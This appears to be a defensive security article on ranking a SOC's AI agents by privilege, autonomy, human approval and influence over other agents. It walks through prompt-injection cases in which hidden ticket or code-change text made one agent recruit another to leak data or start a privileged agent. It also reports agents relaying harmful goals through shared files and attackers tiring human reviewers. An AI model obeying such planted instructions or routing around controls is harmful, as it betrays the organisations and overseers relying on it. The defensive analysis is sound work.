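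These few actions need preventive controls. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an agent's expected harm and concludes that when the harm is irreversible, detecting harmful actions or being able to undo them cannot replace prevention. For the log summariser, prevention means keeping secrets out of what it can read or send.

### When the undo fails

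Calling an action reversible assumes that somebody notices it. A bad exclusion on the endpoint platform takes seconds to remove but may go unnoticed for months, so its blast radius is still large.

The step that reverses an action also has to work. Microsoft says staff can reconnect an isolated computer at any time, but it supplies a script to release computers that stop responding. Each script works on only one computer and expires after three days. Computers that send all their traffic through a VPN may be unable to reach Microsoft's service once isolated, so they may never receive the release command. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* tells staff to copy the script to the affected computer and run it there as an administrator.

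If 60 of the 600 computers in the example need half an hour of such work, the repair takes 75 staff hours instead of 50. It could take much longer if the responder has also isolated the computers that analysts use to open the console. The SOC should keep at least one of these computers that the agent cannot isolate, and practise using it to release others.

An action that expires automatically is reversed even if nobody notices it. In May 2026 Microsoft began previewing a feature that isolates computers without waiting for an analyst and releases them after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft limits it to workstations and to the device involved in the attack. In a case Microsoft describes, the feature isolated the device 128 seconds after the first detection, and the attack did not spread. However,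 an infected computer may return to the network before anyone has cleaned it.

Microsoft also requires 99% precision before the feature acts, so about one isolation in a hundred could be wrong. This figure comes from normal use and may not hold when attackers try to cause false alarms. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could convincingly fake signs of an attack so that the defensive system itself cuts off the company's access. The limits on scope and time still apply during such an attack, so they are better grounds for a lower rank than the system's accuracy.

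### Easy to undo, but costly for an hour

Suppose a hospital's endpoint responder wrongly isolates the computer that displays patients' heart readings at a nurses' station. An analyst can release it in a minute. But if an hour passes before anyone traces the blank screen to the security team, nurses may miss an emergency, and releasing the computer would not undo the harm to the patient.

The estimate therefore needs to include the harm done each hour the change lasts and the harm that remains afterwards. For an office laptop, an hour usually means one person loses that time at work. For the hospital's computer, an hour could lead to a death, so a quick undo lowers the estimate very little, and automatic release after an hour would come too late.

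Vendors give conflicting advice about such equipment, and the concerns on both sides are reasonable. Trend Micro, a security company, recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions because those actions could obstruct key operations. Microsoft lets customers exclude devices from automatic containment but advises against it because exclusions weaken protection. An attacker who takes over an excluded computer can keep using it.

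Partial isolation avoids some of this conflict. Microsoft allows exceptions that keep chosen services running while the device's other traffic stops. The hospital could let heart readings through and block everything else. If that is technically impossible, the platform should reject the agent's requests to isolate these computers, and a person who can telephone the ward should decide. Without either safeguard, the hospital's responder belongs near the top of the ranking, even though staff can undo each of its actions with a click.

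### Which limits should lower a rank

A sceptic could object that worst-case estimates put every agent at the top of the ranking. The log summariser might leak a password that gives access to every system, and the endpoint responder might shut down the whole company's operations. If every agent could cause a catastrophe, the estimates would not help the security manager rank them.

Only enforced limits should lower the estimate of an agent's worst case. Agents have different limits, so their worst cases differ. A responder that must stop after 20 ordinary laptops cannot halt the company, however badly it behaves, but an access approver that can make anyone an administrator still has a catastrophic worst case. The owner of a high-ranking agent can lower its rank by adding a limit and showing that it works.

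Instructions to the agent and vendor advice do not count as limits on what the agent can do. Microsoft recommends blocking no more than 100 unmanaged devices at a time, but this recommendation does not prevent an agent from blocking more. OpenAI warns against relying only on advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation, to prevent effects that must never happen automatically.

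A model's own caution is no substitute for a limit on what it can do. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on everyday tasks with tools, changing one feature of the situation at a time. Removing the review before an action made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe, so the models evidently did not compensate by taking more care.

The limit has to cover every route to the action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that some agents can create sub-agents. If the limit applies to each agent separately, five copies of the responder could isolate 100 computers an hour. The endpoint platform or the connector should count requests from all agents together, and the agent must not be able to change the limit. A tester can check the limit by requesting a 21st isolation within an hour in a test system.

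A rate cap helps little when one action is enough to cause the harm. Limiting the access approver to 20 grants an hour still lets it create 20 administrators. The approver needs a limit on which roles it can grant. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action uses part of the budget according to how irreversible it is, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when the budget runs out. A SOC could apply the same idea to wiping computers, perhaps with a budget of one wipe.

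*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends several layers of limits, from isolating the agent's program to capping its requests and spending, but warns that tighter limits leave the agent less able to do its work. If a real attack reaches 200 computers, an agent capped at disconnecting 20 an hour will leave most of them connected while the attacker spreads. The analyst on duty should be able to raise the cap within a minute, and the higher cap should expire when the attack is over. If it stays in place, the agent's lower rank is no longer justified.

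## Autonomy and human approval

Some of the limits in the invented fleet depend on human approval. An engineer approves any firewall change that lets more traffic through, and somebody approves each administrator role. How far these approvals should lower an agent's rank depends on how often the approvers catch bad requests.

Autonomy is how far an agent may use its privilege without a person deciding first. A firewall agent that can rewrite every rule has high privilege, but its autonomy is low if an engineer must approve each change. A log summariser that writes tickets all night without review has little privilege but high autonomy. AWS makes the same distinction but calls what a system may do its "agency". *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) puts access and human oversight on separate scales.

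An agent's autonomy is low only if another system holds its actions until a person approves them. As with other limits, instructing the agent to wait for approval is not enough.

### Three ladders of autonomy

Companies that apply the same controls to every agent tend to restrict simple agents too much or autonomous ones too little, according to *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) by the research and advisory company Gartner. Gartner therefore sorts agents into four levels and recommends stricter controls at each higher level. Logging and limits on data access are enough for an agent that only reads. An agent that acts on its own also needs continuous monitoring, fast rollback and a mechanism that halts it when it crosses a threshold.

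Agents at Gartner's first two levels have read-only access, so the main boundary is between level 2 and level 3, the first level at which an agent can change anything. This makes the top level very broad. It includes both the log summariser, which writes tickets without approval, and an agent that rewrites firewall rules without approval.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 0, analysts isolate computers by hand. At level 1, the AI ranks alerts and recommends responses. At level 2, it starts isolating computers itself but waits for an analyst's approval before isolating a critical server. At level 3, it isolates compromised computers on its own and involves analysts only in uncertain or unfamiliar cases. At level 4, it contains a whole ransomware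 attack and starts the recovery, while analysts periodically audit its decisions. The main boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where analysts move from approving important actions beforehand to supervising the AI.

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy to allow:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights. Trust rises when the AI explains itself well, has a good record and is certain of its answer.

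The formula can give a powerful agent too much autonomy because high trust can offset even the maximum risk. If both weights are 0.5 and complexity (C) and risk (R) are both at their maximum of 1, autonomy equals trust, so an agent with a trust score of 0.9 qualifies for level 4. A good record on small firewall changes could then justify letting the agent rewrite every rule on its own. A SOC should cap autonomy for its most dangerous actions, however much it trusts the agent.

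Bilal and colleagues sort network operations agents into levels, from a read-only copilot to a closed-loop controller, which keeps making changes and checking the results. For each level, they specify which tools the agent may use and which checks it cannot bypass. The main boundary is where an agent becomes able to propose or execute changes. They also separate proposing from executing, because an agent may draft a new configuration without being able to apply it.

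Bilal and colleagues placed 13 operational systems from published research on this ladder. One was a read-only copilot, seven were analysts that query tools, and five could plan or make limited changes. None was a closed-loop controller, and none had an independently assessed way to undo its changes. A company that lets an agent run its firewalls without approval is therefore giving it more autonomy than any of these systems had.

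The three ladders match up roughly like this:

| What the agent does | Gartner | Mohsin and colleagues | Bilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because a person does the work | No level | Level 0 | No rung |
| Finds and summarises information | Level 1, observe | Level 1 | Read-only copilot |
| Recommends actions to a person | Level 2, advise | Level 1 | Tool-grounded analyst |
| Acts once a person approves | Level 3, act with approval | Level 2 | Write-limited planner |
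| Acts within limits, with a person handling exceptions | Level 4, act autonomously | Level 3 | Write-limited planner or closed-loop controller |
| Acts alone, with a person auditing afterwards | Level 4, act autonomously | Level 4 | Closed-loop controller |

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Giving each agent a single autonomy level works badly when the agent does several kinds of work. Even Mohsin and colleagues' example of level 2 treats critical servers differently from ordinary computers. The Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser presents on the website of the training organisation SANS, instead sets a level for each kind of action. The table has one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse.

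Zeltser sorts actions into five classes:

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Searching the security logs |
| Write | A change the agent can undo in the same system without a saved copy | Isolating a computer or disabling a firewall rule |
| Send | Communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent | Emailing an employee about an alert |
| Spend | Committing money, credits or cloud capacity | Renting extra servers to search old logs |
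| Delete | Removing something that people can only restore from a copy or rebuild | Deleting a firewall rule |

Each class in a workflow then gets one of five levels:

- **L0, manual:** a person does all the work.
- **L1, advisory:** the agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries out every action.
- **L2, supervised:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **L3, conditional:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
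- **L4, independent:** the agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. Mohsin and colleagues emphasise the same boundary.

The row also names an accountable person, who answers for the agent's actions and decides whether to renew its autonomy. Other columns list who approves or reverses which actions, what harm remains possible, and which events would reopen the decision. Every row has an expiry date. If the accountable person has not renewed the row by then, any class at L3 or L4 drops to L2, so the work continues but a person has to approve each action. A significant change to the agent's model also reopens the decision, because it was based on the agent's performance with the old model.

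A row for the firewall agent might put Read at L4 and Delete at L2. Write could be at L3, but only for blocking a single outside address for an hour. An engineer would have to approve any other change. The head of network security would be accountable, and the row would expire after six months. An expiry date helps limit permission creep because somebody has to justify the agent's autonomy again, even if nothing has gone wrong.

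The classes are a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. Granting somebody administrator rights counts as a Write because the agent can remove the rights again, while quarantining a single file counts as a Delete because the file can be restored only from a saved copy. The access approver's most dangerous action is therefore in a milder class than routine cleanup. Zeltser addresses this by asking the security team to judge, for each workflow, how much damage a wrong action could cause and whether someone could undo it before the damage spreads. The team should do this rather than rank actions by class.

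### Ranking actions or agents

If one agent can have several levels of autonomy, it makes sense to rank actions instead of agents. The firewall agent's searches need little oversight, but a rule that opens the network to the outside needs a lot. With a single rank for the whole agent, reviewers would either waste time on the searches or review the dangerous rule too lightly.

However, some risks apply to the whole agent. An attacker who steals the firewall agent's credential can use every permission it grants, and an approval step in the agent's own software will not stop them. Hidden instructions in one ticket can affect everything the agent does for the rest of the session. Shutting the agent down to stop it from deleting rules also stops it from blocking attackers.

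Zeltser recommends giving an agent a separate identity for each workflow, with only the permissions that workflow needs. If that isn't possible, the agent should run at the strictest level set in any of its rows for each class of action. Separate identities are worth the effort because a stolen credential exposes only one workflow. But if one server holds all the identities, anyone who takes it over could use every one.

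A security manager needs to rank actions to decide which ones must wait for human approval, and rank agents to decide whose credentials need the most protection and whose activity people should investigate first. The manager can start by ranking each agent by the most harmful action its credentials permit, then lower its rank if its actions require approval, but only as far as those approvals actually stop bad actions.

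### How often people catch bad requests

The largest body of usage data comes from coding agents. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026), up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but many users evidently did not want to be asked at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

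Experienced users may oversee their agents by watching and interrupting them rather than approving each action. In its earlier study of agent use, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. This kind of oversight works for code that a developer can discard, but much less well for a firewall change that takes effect in a second.

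Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

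Anthropic used these results to promote the automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to care. A firewall engineer would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous rules. The decline over a session is more worrying for a SOC, because people who approve requests all day may tire in the same way.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether reviewers do better with more information. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asks to send the auditor a report, which is a permitted action, but an earlier step has filled the report with raw invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

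| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

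Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. With only 20 people per display, the percentages are imprecise. They may also understate how often engineers would approve unsafe requests in practice, since reviewers who see an unsafe request half the time have more reason to stay alert than an engineer who sees one a year.

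In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Those who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action let through 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but usually approved the action when the assistant asked.

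People might have welcomed some of these extra actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The result is still a warning for anyone filling in an autonomy matrix. A team that puts nearly every action at L2 postpones its decisions until a busy reviewer has to make them one at a time.

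Reviewers also seem to approve more readily as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares early and late reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved over the same period, so less careful reviewing is only one possible explanation.

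In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. The participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A firewall rule that allows too much traffic is a silent mistake, so an engineer could approve one and feel sure it was right.

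### When approval should lower a rank

None of these studies tested SOC analysts, and trained staff should do better. But the results are poor enough that an organisation should not treat its approval step as a reliable barrier until it has tested it. If the firewall agent proposed ten dangerous rules in a year, reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would approve eight or nine. Reviewers who performed like participants using the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study would still approve two or three, and an attacker may need only one.

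Approval therefore makes serious harm less likely but still possible. It is a good reason to rank an agent below a similarly powerful one that acts without approval, but not to rank the firewall agent below an agent that cannot open the network at all. The maximum completed effect counts only what an agent can do before somebody else decides, so it understates the harm an agent can do when its reviewers approve nearly everything.

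An approval step deserves more credit if requests are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. After 300 harmless requests, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it, so requiring approval for everything can be less safe than requiring it for a few actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries.

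The request should also show the exact change, the ticket that prompted it and the systems it affects. The reviewer needs enough expertise to judge the change and should not benefit from approving it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. For the firewall agent, this rules out the employee who opened the ticket.

Approving a whole plan may work better than approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Many probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of autonomy* nevertheless treats plan approval as a higher level of autonomy, because the agent then carries out many steps without asking. A firewall engineer could approve one plan for moving a server that includes every rule the move needs, and the firewall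 could reject any change outside the plan.

An automated check can reduce the number of requests that reach a person, but it should not replace the person for the most dangerous changes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, Anthropic's check missed 17%. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Approval records are weak evidence that human oversight is working. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines code reviews at a financial technology startup, where one reviewer had an agent read the code, checked its findings, and then made the decision. The platform stored only the decision, and a person who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent overlooked. A survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found that those who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily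 look as closely at the actions it asks to take. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review.

A SOC can get better evidence by copying Anthropic's method. Every few weeks, it can mix a harmless simulation of a dangerous request in with the real requests and record whether the reviewer refuses it. If reviewers approve most of these simulated requests, the SOC should rank the agent as though it had no approval step.

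### Waiting for approval while an attack spreads

Slower, more careful approval delays a SOC's response to attacks. Mohsin and colleagues warn that too much human control creates bottlenecks. They argue this without measuring it, but CrowdStrike's finding that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to spread supports it.

If the endpoint responder detects an attacker's program on a salesperson's laptop at 3 a.m., it should isolate the laptop first and call the analyst on duty afterwards. If it had to wait for approval, the analyst might take 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and read the alert. By then, an attacker of average speed would be nine minutes from reaching other computers, and a fast one would have reached them long before. Isolating the laptop by mistake would do little harm, because the salesperson is probably asleep and the analyst can release it before work starts.

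This argument works because the action is narrow. In Zeltser's example for this workflow, the agent starts at L2 and can move to L3 after three months of accurate isolations. It may then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when the detection is highly reliable. A person must still approve isolating a server or a sixth workstation. The SOC should also exclude from automatic isolation any computer that people may urgently need at night.

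Suppose the firewall agent responds to the same alert by proposing a company-wide rule that blocks all file sharing between offices. The rule might stop the attack, but if the alert is false, it could halt the night shift in every warehouse and interrupt backups across the company. A twenty-minute delay is risky here too, but the responder has already isolated the laptop, and the firewall agent can block the attacker's outside address for an hour without approval. These smaller actions give the analyst time to consider the company-wide rule.

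These measures will not be enough if the attack has already reached 200 computers. The company can prepare for that case by writing and approving an emergency rule in advance and testing it during the day, when engineers have time to check what it would break. The agent could switch the rule on only when several independent detections agree, and the rule would expire after 30 minutes unless a person extended it. An attacker might still trigger it on purpose, but this would cause a short disruption without giving the attacker access.

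Speed rarely justifies letting an agent open the network or grant administrator rights without human approval. A supplier whose connection fails at 3 a.m. can usually wait until morning, and if not, the company should wake an engineer. The security manager can therefore give the endpoint responder more autonomy than the firewall agent and still rank it lower for oversight, provided the endpoint platform enforces the limit of five workstations.

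## How one agent reaches further through others

Ranking agents one at a time assumes that each can do only what its own permissions allow. In the invented fleet, the log summariser has no access to a firewall, but it writes tickets that the firewall agent acts on. An attacker who plants text in a log may therefore steer the summariser and, through it, the firewall agent.

### Two cases of one agent recruiting another

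Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a way to make one agent use another's access in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software. Costello set up one agent that summarises tickets and another that can create and change records. Acting as a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, Costello wrote a ticket with hidden instructions. These told any agent reading it to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, or to find another agent if it couldn't.

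When an administrator had the summarising agent process the ticket, that agent called the record-changing agent, which copied the confidential text to where Costello could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, more complex prompts led an agent to give a malicious user an administrator role.

The agents could find each other because ServiceNow's default settings put agents from the same chat channel on one team and let them call each other. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this is expected behaviour and not a bug, so customers have to change the settings themselves.

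Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes a similar weakness in a public Google code repository. One agent sorted code changes that anybody could propose. Only trusted project members could start a second, more powerful agent, by posting a comment that began with a certain tag, but the sorting agent's account also had trusted status. In a copy of the project, Lisichkin proposed a code change with a note that presented posting the tagged comment as a routine step. The sorting agent posted the comment, and the more powerful agent started.

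The powerful agent's credential could edit other people's comments and approve code changes, but a person still had to merge the changes. Google paid no reward because of that requirement, but it deleted the vulnerable workflows, according to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). Shortly after the discovery, the project had also added a new pair of agents with the same weakness. Lisichkin considers each part of the original system defensible by itself, so a reviewer who examined the agents separately could have approved them all.

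### Three kinds of link

A shared resource, such as a ticket or a file, links two agents when one writes to it and the other reads it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies how malicious instructions spread this way during ordinary, authorised tasks, without agents messaging each other directly. These links are easy to miss because no settings page lists them. To find them, the security manager has to compare what each agent can write with what every other agent can read.

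Agents can also send each other messages or delegate tasks. Delegation can make an attacker's text look more trustworthy than it is. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes an agent that reads malicious text in a code repository and passes the task to a sub-agent, which receives it as though it came from a user. The sub-agent can also influence the agent that delegated the task, because that agent reads its reply.

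An agent that approves access is linked to every agent whose access it controls. For example, the access approver could give the firewall agent more rights. If the firewall agent can write something the approver reads, it may be able to influence a decision about its own access.

### How often influence gets through

Experimental results vary on how easily one agent can steer another. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a harmful command when another agent asked it to, and the request needed no hidden instructions.

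Attackers did worse in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026). Most attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the other two did not repeat it. But in a system where one agent coordinates several others, a prompt that failed in all five trials succeeded in three out of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. An attacker can often write thousands of log entries, so a low success rate per attempt gives a SOC little protection.

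*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Attacks that travelled in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. This figure probably overstates the risk from current models, because Paul and Nandy used three older models and reported the highest success rate among them for each type of attack.

If one agent can influence another, that is a reason to raise the first agent's rank, but the influence does not give it full control over the second.

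### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Even a small fleet of agents can have many links, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to decide which ones matter. Least privilege limits what each agent may access, while Parisel's "least autonomy" also counts what an agent might do by influencing others.

The calculation starts by arranging the company's resources in a tree. The whole company is at depth 0, its divisions are at depth 1, and individual resources such as a ticket queue are at the ends of the branches. The distance between two different resources is:

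distance = multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources. The multiplier runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Each resource inherits the sensitivity of the branches above it, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' multipliers.

| Lowest branch containing both resources | Distance with multiplier 1 | Distance with multiplier 2 |
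|---|---|---|
| Whole company (depth 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Division (depth 1) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Team (depth 2) | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

Each step down the tree divides the distance by four, and sensitivity can at most double it, so two resources in different divisions always count as further apart than two in the same division.

The next step is to find the links between agents that connect distant or sensitive parts of the company. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. A meeting counts as a link only if its influence value reaches a threshold the company sets. For a shared resource, this value is the greatest distance between anything the writing agent can write and anything the reading agent can read. For direct messages, it is the greatest distance between any resource one agent can use and any resource the other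 can use, and the link runs both ways.

Suppose the ticket queue and the firewall settings belong to different teams in the IT division, so their lowest shared branch is at depth 1. The log summariser writes tickets. The firewall agent reads them, and it also reads the current firewall settings before changing a rule. The two agents meet at the ticket queue, and the greatest distance is between the tickets and the firewall settings:

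- With multiplier 1, the value is 2^−3 = 0.125.
- With multiplier 2, because the firewall settings are highly sensitive, it is 0.25.

A threshold of 0.2 keeps the link in the second calculation but not in the first. Any multiplier of at least 1.6 would be enough to keep it.

An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it, or any agent it can reach through links, can do. The summariser's effective autonomy therefore includes adding, disabling and deleting firewall rules. If the firewall agent had a link to the endpoint responder, the summariser's effective autonomy would also include isolating computers. Parisel intends this as a worst case and does not claim that the influence would succeed at every step.

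Approval does not create a link in this theory. Parisel covers it with a separate test for "collusion", which does not require the agents to intend anything. The test flags two agents if one can approve the other's access and a chain of links lets either influence the other. It also flags chains of links between parts of the company that policy requires staff to keep apart.

In Parisel's example, one agent requests access and writes supporting evidence into a queue, and another reads the evidence and decides whether to grant the request. Each agent stays within a separate limit on how far apart the resources in its effective autonomy may be. The test still flags them because the requesting agent can influence the decision. A review of each agent's own permissions would probably miss this influence.

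### What the calculation leaves out

The distance does not depend on what an agent does to a resource, so reading a firewall rule and deleting it count the same, as Parisel acknowledges. For shared resources, the formula includes only what the reading agent can read. If the firewall agent could change the firewall settings without reading them, the value would drop to zero and the link would disappear, even though the agent could do just as much damage. A security manager who uses the formula should therefore also include everything the reading agent can change.

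The result also depends on how someone draws the tree. If the ticket queue and the firewalls belong to the same team at depth 2, the value is at most 0.0625 and a threshold of 0.2 removes the link, even though the agents and their permissions haven't changed.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would restore the link but also add many others. If chains of links connected all four agents in both directions, each would have the same effective autonomy, and the calculation could no longer help rank them.

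The sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so they leave out the main danger of the endpoint responder, which is that it could stop people from using their computers.

Parisel has applied the theory only to an invented company, and nobody has shown that a particular threshold picks out the links that lead to incidents. The method is more useful for finding links than for measuring them. A security manager with four agents can list every pair that meets and judge each directly, but with 400 agents, the numbers could help decide which links to examine first.

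### Giving a group its highest member's tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a system of several agents the highest risk tier of any agent in it, because the effects of a high-risk agent can spread to the others. This rule is much simpler because it needs no tree or threshold, and it would put the log summariser in the same tier as the firewall agent.

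Treating connected agents as one system can be too strict because it ignores the direction of influence. Suppose another agent reads closed tickets and draws a monthly chart that no other agent reads. It cannot influence the firewall agent, but it would get the same tier. In a fleet where most agents use the ticketing system, nearly all of them could end up in the top tier.

The rule can also be too lenient. One agent might read confidential logs but be unable to communicate outside the company, while another emails suppliers but has no access to sensitive data. Each might deserve a middle tier on its own. If the first can send text to the second, together they can leak the logs, but the highest tier in the group is still the middle one. Applying Meta's Rule of Two to each agent separately could miss this too.

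The highest-tier rule is a sensible default for a few agents that work closely together, until somebody has mapped their links. After that, an agent that can steer a more powerful one should usually rank just below it, because attempts to steer an agent often fail, and when they succeed, the limits on the more powerful agent still apply. For example, if the firewall itself rejects any rule that opens the network to the outside, the summariser cannot get such a rule accepted by writing a persuasive ticket. However, the summariser should rank higher if it can steer several powerful agents.

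### Breaking a link

The company can lower an agent's rank without reducing its permissions by breaking a link. This is easiest when the company controls both agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an organisation can act on a whole system when it governs every agent in it, but not when other organisations' agents take part. A SOC may therefore need a vendor's agreement to change how the vendor's agent passes on information.

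One approach is to restrict what agents can send each other. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent that reads untrusted text pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. In tests on a shopping agent and a calendar agent, the method stopped every attack without reducing performance. For an agent that fixes software bugs, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.9% to 0%, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45%, because these formats can't express much of the useful detail in a bug report.

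Many firewall requests would fit a set format. The summariser could send only an outside address, a reason from a fixed list and a duration, so the firewall agent would never see the summariser's free text. These values could be false, so the firewall still needs its list of addresses that the agent cannot block.

An independent check can catch false values. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. For example, a program could compare the summariser's claim with the firewall's own traffic counts before the firewall agent acts.

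A second AI agent is a weaker check if it sees the summariser's conclusion first. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models rely too much on other agents' opinions, even when these are wrong. The second agent should therefore reach its own conclusion first. It should also use different records where possible, because planted text that misleads the summariser may mislead it too.

The agencies also recommend using separate agents to read information and to make changes. AppOmni applies this to ServiceNow by putting harmless and powerful agents on different teams, so that they cannot call each other to delegate work, and by requiring a person to supervise the powerful tools. However, agents on different teams may still share tickets.

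In Paul and Nandy's results, restricting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every observed attempt to use other tools, but attacks in messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. The firewall agent's role includes changing firewall rules, so an attacker who steers it can change them without any other tool.

Paul and Nandy reduced the 31% to 2.8% by adding to each message a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents had contributed to it. Signatures stop an attacker from forging a message. They would do less for the invented fleet, because the summariser would sign misleading tickets as well as accurate ones. The trusted account in Google's repository had the same weakness, since it showed who had posted the comment but not who had prompted it. The record of contributors is more useful here. If it also showed that a ticket drew on text from outside the company,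 the ticketing system could hold the ticket for a person to approve.

Blocking one route may leave another open. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with agents that had harmful goals. When the researchers switched off the agents' memory tool, some passed the goals on through shared files instead. In the invented fleet, the firewall agent might stop reading the summariser's tickets but still read an analyst's ticket that quotes one of them.

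The security manager should therefore test the whole route in a copy of the fleet, by planting harmless instructions in a log and checking whether the firewall agent acts on them. The test should use many versions of the instructions, since a single failed attempt proves little. If the firewall agent acts on any version, the summariser should keep its higher rank.

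## How published schemes score and tier agents

The security manager now has to weigh each agent's effective privilege, the systems it controls, the harm it could still do within its limits, its autonomy and its influence on other agents. Several organisations have published schemes that combine such factors into a score or a tier. A company that uses one doesn't have to invent its own, but different schemes can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

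### CBRA multiplies four scores

Assessors who use the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) start from the worst that could happen if an AI system makes a mistake or somebody misuses it. They then score four factors from 1 to 3 and multiply the scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

| Factor | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
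|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality: what breaks if the system is unavailable, wrong or hostile | Conveniences and nonessential analysis | Productivity or routine decisions, with a workable fallback | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties |
| Autonomy: how far it acts without approval | It recommends, and people make any changes | It takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policy rules | It chains tools, starts jobs or other agents, or adjusts its own instructions |
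| Permission: what it can read, change or delegate | Narrow, read-only access to nonsensitive data | Targeted changes, or reading sensitive data in a well-separated system | Changing production systems or policies, moving data between trust zones, or impersonating users |
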